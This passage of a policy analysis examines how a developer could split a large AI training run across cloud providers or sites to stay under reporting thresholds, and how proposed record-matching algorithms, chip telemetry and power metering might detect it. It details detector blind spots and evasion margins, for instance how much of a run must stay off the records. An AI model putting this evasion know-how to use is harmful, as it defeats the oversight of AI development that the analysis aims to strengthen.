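President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put some of these ideas into US policy. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s can perform in about a month.

A developer that split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the general limit, equally between two cloud providers would have had to report it, because the duty covered the whole model. But Heim and colleagues point out that the order specified no way to verify these reports. Each provider would have recorded 6 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with both an honest report and a false claim that the model stayed well under the limit.

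The order instead defined a large computing cluster by its speed. The definition covered machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed. Companies had to declare the location and total computing power of such clusters, whoever used them.

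The test run needs about 35,000 H100s if it lasts 100 days. A data center of that size would have been exempt even if the customer had not split the run, and each half needs only about 17,600. If the halves ran inside larger clusters, the government would have known that both clusters existed, but not that they were training the same model.

For reports about foreign customers, the order combined the two limits until Commerce could set its own. A model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of reportable size. Read literally, this provisional test excluded our run whether it used two small clusters or one cluster of 35,000 chips. A developer with enough time could have avoided the test without splitting the run, by using a single cluster below the reportable size.

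### The proposed cloud rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to identify the beneficial owners behind foreign accounts. Providers would also have had to set up customer identification programmes and collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

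Lawfare explains that under a second duty, a provider would have had to report when it or one of its resellers became aware that a foreign customer was buying computing to train a large AI model. The report would include the compute the customer expected to use, the planned start and end dates and information about the model. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* says the definition of a large model referred to the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general model that could threaten security. It found the definition somewhat circular and hard to pin down.

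Whether a provider would have reported half of the test run depends mainly on what it knew. If a foreign customer described the whole project to one provider, that provider could recognise that the model was large enough to report and give its expected total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the customer didn't mention the second provider, each would see a run half that size and might conclude that it had nothing to report. In a sequential split, the second provider would receive a half-trained model and might mistake the remaining work for a small project. The duty would not have covered a US customer's run. Heim and colleagues recommended extending record keeping to domestic customers partly for that reason.

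The proposed rule also covered resellers, which Lawfare describes as intermediaries that bundle a cloud provider's infrastructure and services and sell them to others. US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers also ran identification programmes. *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, stresses that the regime would reach resellers around the world through their US suppliers.

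This would have helped with one kind of split, in which a customer rented half its computing from Amazon and half from a reseller of Amazon's cloud. Both halves would run on Amazon's machines, and Amazon could have combined them if the reseller passed on the customer's identity. If the reseller used Microsoft's cloud instead, Amazon and Microsoft would each see one half, as in any other split between two providers. A foreign company that rented out its own chips would not be a reseller.

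### What became of the order and the rule

President Trump's administration revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended its reporting thresholds. The revocation did not by itself end the proposed rule's identity checks, because they were also based on an order Trump issued in 2021 to combat malicious cyber activity.

Commerce nevertheless appears never to have put the rule into force. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for a KYC regime to fill a "glaring gap" in cloud oversight, which would make little sense if the identity checks had taken effect. It cites Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

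The reporting duties for cloud providers seem to have remained a proposal, so they produced no reports from which to judge feasibility or to learn how many split runs providers would have missed. Ansari therefore gives the executive order too much credit in arguing that it showed reporting by providers to be operationally feasible, although nobody has tested the accuracy of such reports against customers who try to evade them. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 does impose duties on providers, but it measures the capacity a customer can use instead of the operations in a training run.

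## A proposed method for matching workloads across providers

In a March 2026 paper in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, Seferis and Fist propose a way to combine providers' records so that a regulator can recognise a divided run. They conclude that detecting compute structuring is "probably both feasible and practical to implement", but they support this only by argument. They did not test their algorithms on real or simulated data, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

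### Five assumptions

The method works only if five things are true:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic, energy use and chip activity without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body.
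5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The first assumption looks doubtful for a divided run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates clouds for AI computing, gave medals to 37 of them. The ratings don't show that all 37 could train a leading model, but a provider that can't may still be able to supply a fifth of the work. The number of providers matters for the fourth assumption because each additional one is another company that has to report, although Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important.

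The second assumption has the best support, since Heim and colleagues found in their interviews that companies often collect such readings already. The third is weaker, because Seferis and Fist write that providers must already verify their customers' identities, but the US rule that would have required this for foreign customers appears never to have taken effect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow to keep up with the risk of structuring. Seferis and Fist describe the fourth assumption as only partially implemented. They consider the technical part easy but the politics hard, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common body and procedure.

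The fifth assumption also defines success as delaying secret training rather than making it impossible. Seferis and Fist call the outcome "effectively safe" if an evader needs three years or more, because by then other developers will have moved ahead and regulators will have had time to react. This standard is reasonable for keeping an evader away from the frontier, but it is less satisfactory if the threshold marks a capability level that is dangerous in itself, since a model that is completed three years late can still do the same harm.

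### The two algorithms

The first algorithm sorts individual jobs. If the customer declares a job to be training, the provider accepts the declaration. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines (how much data they can exchange per second). A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds, potentially training if it reaches one or two, and non-training if it reaches none.

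The second algorithm takes one customer's potential training jobs and looks for combinations that could form a single run. For every time interval, it makes three checks:

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines the sequential and parallel jobs that exchanged this much data.

If the operations or the operations per second of any combination reach the threshold, the customer is due for inspection.

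| Threshold | For individual jobs | For combinations of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 10^24, if the legal threshold is 10^26 | The legal threshold |
| Operations per second | So low that training a leading model would take three to four years | The same |
| Bandwidth between machines | That of the best current connections between chips | Not tested again |
| Data exchanged between clusters | Not tested | Model size × expected number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

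The total-compute cutoff for individual jobs is one hundredth of the legal threshold because several smaller jobs may add up to a large run. The cutoff for the rate of compute doesn't need to be lowered, because consecutive jobs run at the same speed as the undivided run would. Seferis and Fist therefore claim that the method is effective when a run is split into consecutive jobs.

To illustrate the exchange threshold, suppose the model has one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, and the developer updates it a million times. If its copies exchange two terabytes at every update, each copy sends two million terabytes over the run. Dividing this by 1,000 gives a threshold of 2,000 terabytes, or 20 terabytes a day over 100 days. A large company might move that much between clouds for backups, so the amount alone would not prove that two jobs belong together.

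Seferis and Fist claim that the method also detects parallel splits unless the parts can train almost independently. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in exchanges would leave a large, regular flow of data, though this depends on how sparse the exchanges can become at the scale of leading models. They add that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, which would make any exchange suspicious. But some developers already train across several data centers for ordinary reasons, such as having too little power at any one site.

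If a regulator followed the second algorithm literally, it would miss workloads split sequentially across providers, because the algorithm's input lists only jobs that are running or that customers have submitted for the future. When the fifth provider in such a split begins its share, the first four jobs have finished and are no longer on the list. The regulator would have to keep finished jobs on record for at least as long as a developer might spend training one model.

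### The example run

Seferis and Fist give no number for the rate threshold, but it follows from their three-year standard. For a run of 10^26 operations,

rate threshold = 10^26 ÷ (3 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second.

About 1,070 H100s would reach this rate at peak speed, or about 2,670 at 40% utilisation. With the four-year standard, the numbers fall to about 800 and 2,000.

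The table applies this threshold to the example run. The last column assumes that every provider reports and that the regulator recognises the customer and connects the parallel jobs.

| How the customer runs 10^26 operations | Operations per second at each provider | Multiple of the rate threshold | Total the regulator can add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five providers in sequence, 100 days | 1.2 × 10^19 | 11 | 10^26 |
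| Five providers in parallel, 100 days | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2.2 | 10^26 |
| Five in parallel, 40% on owned chips, 100 days | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1.3 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Five providers in parallel, 18 months | 4.2 × 10^17 | 0.4 | 10^26 |

In the first three rows, each provider's share exceeds the rate threshold by itself. The customer is therefore flagged for inspection five times before anyone combines records, even if 40% of the work runs on owned chips. This makes the rate threshold the strongest part of the proposal against a developer in a hurry, and it doesn't require providers to share data about their customers.

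It protects less well against a patient one. The three-year standard holds for one provider, or for several used in sequence. When providers work in parallel, their rates add up, so two providers just below the threshold could finish the run in slightly over 18 months. In the last row, each provider supplies 2 × 10^25 operations at less than half the threshold rate. Each job still counts as potential training because it exceeds 10^24 operations, but no provider can see a reason to inspect the customer. The regulator has to add the five records together, which works only if it can tell that they belong together.

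### Recognising the same customer

The second algorithm starts from a customer's identity and never combines different customers' jobs. If five separate legal entities rent the five shares over 18 months, the regulator sees five customers with 2 × 10^25 operations each. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could report identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. All providers would have to use the same identifier for a given customer, so somebody would need to issue identifiers centrally or derive them from a common record. Subsidiaries of the same company should also share an identifier, which requires tracing them to their ultimate parent. Even a complete ownership register would not connect two independent companies that had agreed to train a model together.

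Grouping customers more broadly can combine unrelated projects. If a regulator groups customers by ultimate parent, it adds together the projects of every subsidiary. Resellers create the same problem, because the provider may record hundreds of a reseller's clients as one very large customer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the most cautious position. It recommends assuming that one actor may be coordinating all of a cloud's customers and may have split a workload among them, in sequence or in parallel. Shell companies would then no longer help an evader, but the customers' combined compute would be weak evidence of a large training run. For example, State of AI's *Compute Index*, a list of large clusters, shows the cloud company Voltage Park with 24,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, its customers would together perform 10^26 operations about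 every four months, even if their work was unrelated.

If one of the five providers does not report, the regulator finds 8 × 10^25 operations. If two do not report, or if the customer moves 40% of the run to owned hardware, it finds 6 × 10^25. Both totals are below the legal threshold of 10^26, but the customer is still due for inspection because the second algorithm also tests the combined rate. Over 18 months, these totals come to about 1.6 and 1.2 times the rate threshold. If three providers do not report, the rate falls to about 0.8 times the threshold and the customer is no longer due for inspection. To avoid inspection, a customer training over 18 months therefore has to keep more than half of the run out of the records, on its own chips or with providers that do not report, perhaps in countries that have not joined the system.

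A lower threshold for combined totals would make this harder. At 4 × 10^25, the regulator would still notice the customer even if it missed three of the customer's five providers. But it would also have to investigate every customer who had actually used only 40% of the legal limit.

### Searching the combinations

As written, the second algorithm checks every subset of a customer's jobs. There are 2^n subsets of n jobs, so 20 jobs have about a million, and each additional job doubles the number. The 58 jobs in RAND's example have about 2.9 × 10^17 subsets. Checking them all at a billion per second would take nine years, and large customers submit far more than 58 jobs.

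Most of this search is unnecessary. The rate of several consecutive jobs is the time-weighted average of their individual rates, so it can't be higher than the fastest job's rate, and checking each job separately gives the same answer as checking every subset. Totals are also manageable because adding a job never makes a total smaller. A standard scheduling method finds the largest total among non-overlapping jobs, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of jobs. For parallel jobs, the regulator can group those linked by large exchanges of data and then add up each group.

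The more serious problem is that the algorithm links sequential jobs by the customer's name alone. It counts data exchange as evidence for parallel jobs, but if a company trains ten unrelated small models in a row, it adds up their operations as though they were one model. It also sets no limit on the time between jobs, so if the regulator keeps finished jobs on record indefinitely, any large customer eventually reaches 10^26 operations. An inspector could separate these cases by checking whether each job continued from the weights of the last, but providers do not normally collect the information about the model needed to do this.

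### Ordinary customers above the rate threshold

About 1,070 H100s is a small amount of computing by current standards. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* puts 1,000 H100s at 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents in January. If every chip ran at peak speed, that would be enough for about 14,000 customers to reach the threshold at the same time. The real number is certainly far lower, because a few companies use much of the capacity, but it could still be in the hundreds or thousands.

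The threshold has no minimum duration either. A customer who runs 1,070 H100s at peak speed for one hour performs less than 4 × 10^21 operations, about 26,000 times fewer than the example run, and is still due for inspection. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting the chips for a whole day costs about $77,000. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms on the grounds that only a few companies can finance the training of a leading model, but far more can afford to rent this many chips for a day.

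Some of this work is unrelated to training language models. State of AI lists 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips in JUPITER, a German research supercomputer, and 10,752 in Alps, a Swiss one. Research centers operate these machines themselves, so a cloud provider would not report them, but they show that scientific computing can exceed the rate threshold many times over.

Serving finished models to users produces even larger numbers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and reports that the company split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving. Serving alone would then have used more than 800,000, or about 800 times the threshold measured at peak speed. The lowest of Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers, 615,000 for SpaceXAI, is also hundreds of times the threshold, so an alarm about any of them would give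 a regulator no new information.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but weakens protection. At ten times the rate, about 10,700 H100s at peak speed, far fewer ordinary customers would reach the threshold, but a developer could complete the 10^26 run at one provider in about 110 days without reaching it. Keeping the original rate and also requiring a total of at least 10^24 operations would be better. A customer exactly at that rate needs 11 days to perform that many operations, so short jobs would no longer trigger an inspection. The example run would still trigger one in each of the first three rows of the table.

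Progress in training methods has the opposite effect. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. If a regulator lowered its thresholds to match, the rate would fall to around 360 H100s after one year and 120 after two. More ordinary customers would then exceed it each year, even if the market did not grow.

### Why the method needs workload classification

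Workload classification determines which jobs enter the total, because the second algorithm doesn't process any job that the first labels as non-training. Seferis and Fist think a rough classification is enough, because a customer can add activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. This argument is convincing for jobs well above the thresholds. But rough classification works there because the algorithm measures only size and doesn't try to distinguish training from serving or scientific work, so someone still has to make that distinction for every flagged customer.

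Rahman and Tajdari (2026) go further in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, arguing that the defence against structuring fails if providers cannot reliably classify the work on their own chips. This overstates the danger for large jobs, which would be inspected however the classifier labelled them. It is still a fair practical warning, because inspectors who have to check thousands of harmless customers may never get to the one that matters.

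Simple measurements do not separate training from other work well. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100 and compared how many operations each performed per byte moved from memory. In 35% of them, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. Individual programs can be profiled in more detail, but a method they cite adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, which no provider could impose on its customers.

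### Chip telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari therefore used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They sampled these readings once per second in 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 served finished models and 185 did other work, such as physics simulations or video processing. They then trained a classifier to recognise patterns over time in 30-second stretches of the recordings.

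The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of runs it had not seen before. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and mislabelled 3.06% of other runs as training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth it had not seen, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%.

At these error rates, most flags would be false alarms in a market where hidden training is rare. In the experiment, 62% of the runs were training. Suppose instead that 1,000 customers above the rate threshold say they are not training, and ten of them are. With one classification per customer, the provider would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 of the 990 honest customers, so only about a quarter of those flagged would be training. Checking continuously would make this worse. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, each chip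 doing other work would raise about 88 false alarms a day. Providers would have to pool results over hours and across many chips, which helps only if the errors are not concentrated in particular kinds of work.

The classifier also identifies only whether a workload is training, which is less than the regulator needs to know. A customer fine-tuning a small model on 3,000 chips is training, and so is a university with a large but harmless project. Classification removes serving and scientific work from the list, but the provider still has to identify the customer and estimate the compute.

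Nobody knows how well these results apply to a leading training run. The experiments used at most eight chips in a single machine, whereas each provider in the five-way parallel split supplies about 5,900. All the chips tested were made by Nvidia, so the results do not cover the Google and Amazon chips that provide much of Anthropic's capacity.

The readings must also be genuine. This is a smaller problem for rented computing, because the cloud provider controls its own machines and can collect the readings itself. On owned hardware, the developer controls the software that reports the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent the values or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, serving and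 other work with 97% accuracy on models that their classifier had not seen. The probe belongs to the inspector, but someone has to install it and probably guard it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for useful signals in the timing of computations when neither the machine nor its chip can be trusted.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from the customer's declaration instead. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and built a detector from examples of idling and serving, but not training. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate would be tolerable on a single chip, but 1,070 chips with independent monitors and the same error rate would produce more than 120 false alarms per hour. The recordings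 must also cover everything the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out idling, the detector signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

### Data-center power

A power meter at the entrance to a data center avoids the need to monitor thousands of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute and then exchange updates in step, about once per second, so the site's power consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving models also makes consumption fluctuate, but without a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the training rhythm even when its speed drifts.

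They tested the detector on simulated data centers. In each, one main job, either training or serving, accounted for 90% of peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. With the false alarm rate set at 1% of five-minute windows, the detector found training in at least 96%. The metering requirement is modest: at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

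A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would still produce almost three false alarms a day at every site, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from successive windows. They set the combined test to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site. In 2,000 simulated days without large-scale training, it raised three alarms. At the simulated rate, a regulator monitoring 100 data centers would investigate a false alarm about once a week.

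The simulation is the main weakness. Its model of training comes from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the model of serving themselves and had no recordings from a real data center to check it against. They also list legitimate sources of a regular rhythm, including power controllers, servers that only process incoming prompts, and large batches of offline work. A real site might therefore produce more false alarms than the simulated ones, and the same harmless sources could trigger them repeatedly.

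In the telemetry and power studies, disguising training workloads reduced detection to below half in the hardest cases, but most attempts failed, and many made training slower or less efficient.

A site meter is also of limited use for matching workloads across providers because it measures all the customers in a building together. It can show that someone is training, but not which customer. The second algorithm cannot use this result unless the provider links it to an account. Metering is more promising for hardware that a developer owns, where the user is obvious and no provider keeps records.

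Even there, the regulator would not learn how much training took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computation from a power recording, but Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy is only a weak limit when the operator wants to deceive. If 40% of the example run were on owned chips, a meter might show that the site was training, but the regulator could not rely on it to count the missing 4 × 10^25 operations.

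## Training one model at separate sites

When a customer trains one model at several sites in parallel, the sites have to exchange data throughout the run. Seferis and Fist rely on this traffic to link the jobs. The traffic also used to make such splits impractical, because the sites needed connections as fast as those inside a data center. Since 2023, researchers have reduced it by factors of hundreds or thousands. But the largest model publicly known to have been trained this way over the internet used only about a twentieth of the compute at which the European Union's strictest duties for AI models begin.

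### Why parallel training normally needs fast links

In data parallelism, every site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. At each step, each site computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. The sites average their gradients before updating their copies, so the copies stay identical. Each exchange is about as large as the model because a gradient contains one number per parameter.

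Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, each site sends the other 140 gigabytes after every step. If each step takes 40 seconds to compute and the link between the sites carries 1 gigabit per second, each transfer takes almost 19 minutes and the chips are idle for 97% of the time. The customer would need a link of 560 gigabits per second to cut the wait to 2 seconds.

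The sites can instead train independently for several steps and then exchange only the accumulated change to the model's weights. Each transfer is as large as before, but there are fewer of them.

| Steps between exchanges | Data each site sends over 100,000 steps | Share of time the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 terabytes | 97% |
| 30 | 467 terabytes | 48% |
| 100 | 140 terabytes | 22% |
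| 500 | 28 terabytes | 5% |

Developers can shorten the wait further by compressing the updates or by sending them while the chips keep computing. But copies that train alone drift apart, so averaging them may produce a worse model.

### From DiLoCo to INTELLECT-1

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a method for limiting this loss that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces its ideas to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without pooling their data. DiLoCo repeats four steps:

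1. Every site starts from the same weights and trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own data.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
3. The sites average these differences.
4. A second optimiser (a rule for adjusting the weights) treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting weights. Every site continues from the result.

With M sites, the average in the third step is

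average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights).

The second optimiser uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this gives much better models than simply averaging the weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small drop in performance.

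DiLoCo sends less data in total but still sends the whole model at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, which also lowers peak traffic.

The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. The run took 6 × 10^22 operations on up to 112 H100s spread over several continents. The sites trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) puts the average exchange at 8.3 minutes, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time.

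The resulting model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7%. Meta trained on twice as much text, so the gap does not measure the effect of splitting training across sites alone. Consilience, a later 40-billion-parameter model from the startup Nous Research, scored 24.2%, about what guessing among four options would give.

### Covenant-72B and larger claims

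Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, was the first of these models to perform nearly as well as conventionally trained models of its size. It has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. A program tested whether each contribution improved the model and selected which to include.

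The participants trained separately for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. They sent only the largest changes, at very low precision, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced each update to about 2 gigabytes, more than 146 times smaller than a full update at four bytes per number. Lidin and colleagues report an average pause of 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. That pause looks too short, since sending 2 gigabytes takes more than two minutes at the upload limit they assume, 110 megabits per second. Perhaps the participants had faster connections.

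Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models differ in their training text and methods, so these scores don't show how much splitting the training across sites hurt performance. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, similarly describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

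Some developers claim to have trained larger models, but more parameters do not necessarily mean more compute. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections. The company has promised to retrain the model publicly, which would make the claim easier to check.

Another large model, Orion-100B, was trained only in a short test. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the developers stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 6.6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/700 of the number used for Covenant-72B. The developers divided the model itself among single chips at five US data centers, so no participant had to hold a complete copy. Training ran at about 65% of the speed that Cruz gives for chips in one place.

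BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an April plan to train a far larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. No run of that size appears to have been completed since.

### Decoupled DiLoCo and mixed chips

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, all sites wait for the slowest one, which wastes time if a customer rents different chips from different providers. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes the wait. A central program collects fragments of the model from the sites that are ready, combines them and sends back the result, while every site keeps training. The program needs only one site for an update, but it first gives the others a short grace period. It also gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.

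Douillard and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training. In one test, eight groups of chips trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% with ordinary training, and 58.8% on image benchmarks, against 58.7%. These differences are too small to show a loss. Tests of models with up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

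*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In Google's simulations, training across eight data centers required 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. The figures for more than a million chips also come from simulated hardware failures, because the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

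Google tested mixed hardware by training a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its TPUs. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers varied the speeds by a further 10%. When every group waited for the others, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. The new method raised this to 100%, with nearly the same benchmark scores. Without the grace period, the average image score fell from 37.6% to 25.7%.

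This is good evidence that one run can combine older and newer chips of the same family, but weaker evidence that it can combine Google's chips with Nvidia's or Amazon's. A customer like Anthropic would have to do that to spread one run across its main suppliers.

Older experiments found a higher cost. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same quality. At the same rate, five sites would need about 1.37 times as much:

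1.5^(log 5 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.37.

To match the quality of an undivided 10^26-operation run, a customer would then need 1.37 × 10^26 operations, and each of the five providers would count 2.7 × 10^25 instead of 2 × 10^25. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the undivided run costs about $210 million, so the split would add nearly $80 million. The 37% increase is probably too high an estimate for a leading model, because Google found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but nobody has publicly measured the loss at that scale.

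### Developers' own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, whereas in decentralised training a community supplies the computing and no central body is in charge. A developer that rents from five clouds is doing distributed training, even if it borrows methods from decentralised projects.

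Leading developers already train this way on their own networks. Kryś and co-authors say OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained in several data centers, although the distances between the centers are unknown. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, which Google was connecting with high-bandwidth fiber.

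With links of this kind, developers can keep exchanging updates between sites after every training step. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips, first in one data center and then split between two about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical example. The example connects 23 sites with 4,800 kilometers of fibre to train a 72-trillion-parameter model using 5 × 10^28 operations. Each training step takes about 4.8 seconds, and each exchange between sites takes about 0.22 seconds at 6 million gigabits per second. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get enough power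 for one.

These cases show that developers who can pay for fibre can train one model across distant sites, but they don't show that a customer could do the same across rival clouds. The customer would need high-capacity connections at every provider, and the contracts and construction would attract attention.

### Distance from the legal thresholds

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the relevant thresholds as 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. The table compares the public tests with the EU threshold, again calculating operations as six times the parameters times the tokens.

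| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Factor needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 15,000 |

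A decentralised training run would need about 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B to reach 10^26 FLOP. The following dates are extrapolated from past growth. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that rate continued from March 2026, the largest run would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. But compute grew only eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029.

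Epoch AI also estimated how much computing such projects could gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak, enough for 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If AI training attracted as much hardware investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations might be possible. Epoch AI thinks frontier training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips for it this decade.

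Epoch AI seems to have overestimated the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B, which it put at 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, the whole run would have taken about six days. The length and number of the rounds suggest about 80 days, which implies a speed of about 7 × 10^16. The network would then be about 4,000 times slower than the leading data centers, not 300 times as Epoch AI calculated.

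A large cloud customer doesn't need volunteers, because it can rent 5,900 chips from each of five providers. With only five copies of the model, it would also lose less quality than a network with thousands of copies. However, low-communication training remains unproven for a model with a trillion parameters, about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B.

### Handing over saved weights

Training a model at one site after another requires no new training method and no link between sites during training. At each handover, the customer only has to copy a checkpoint, the saved state of the run, to the next provider.

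The weights of the trillion-parameter model in the 10^26 run take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the customer also needs the data the optimiser keeps from earlier steps. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the software stores the weights and both averages at four bytes each, the checkpoint is 12 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, so four handovers take less than half a day in a 100-day run.

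Cloud providers usually charge for data that leaves their clouds. At an assumed $0.09 per gigabyte, in line with large providers' list prices in recent years, transferring the full checkpoint once costs $1,080, and transferring the weights alone costs $180. Four full transfers cost about $4,300, or 0.002% of the $210 million for chips. If the next provider's 29,000 chips sat idle until the copy finished, the customer would pay about $230,000 for that idle time at each handover.

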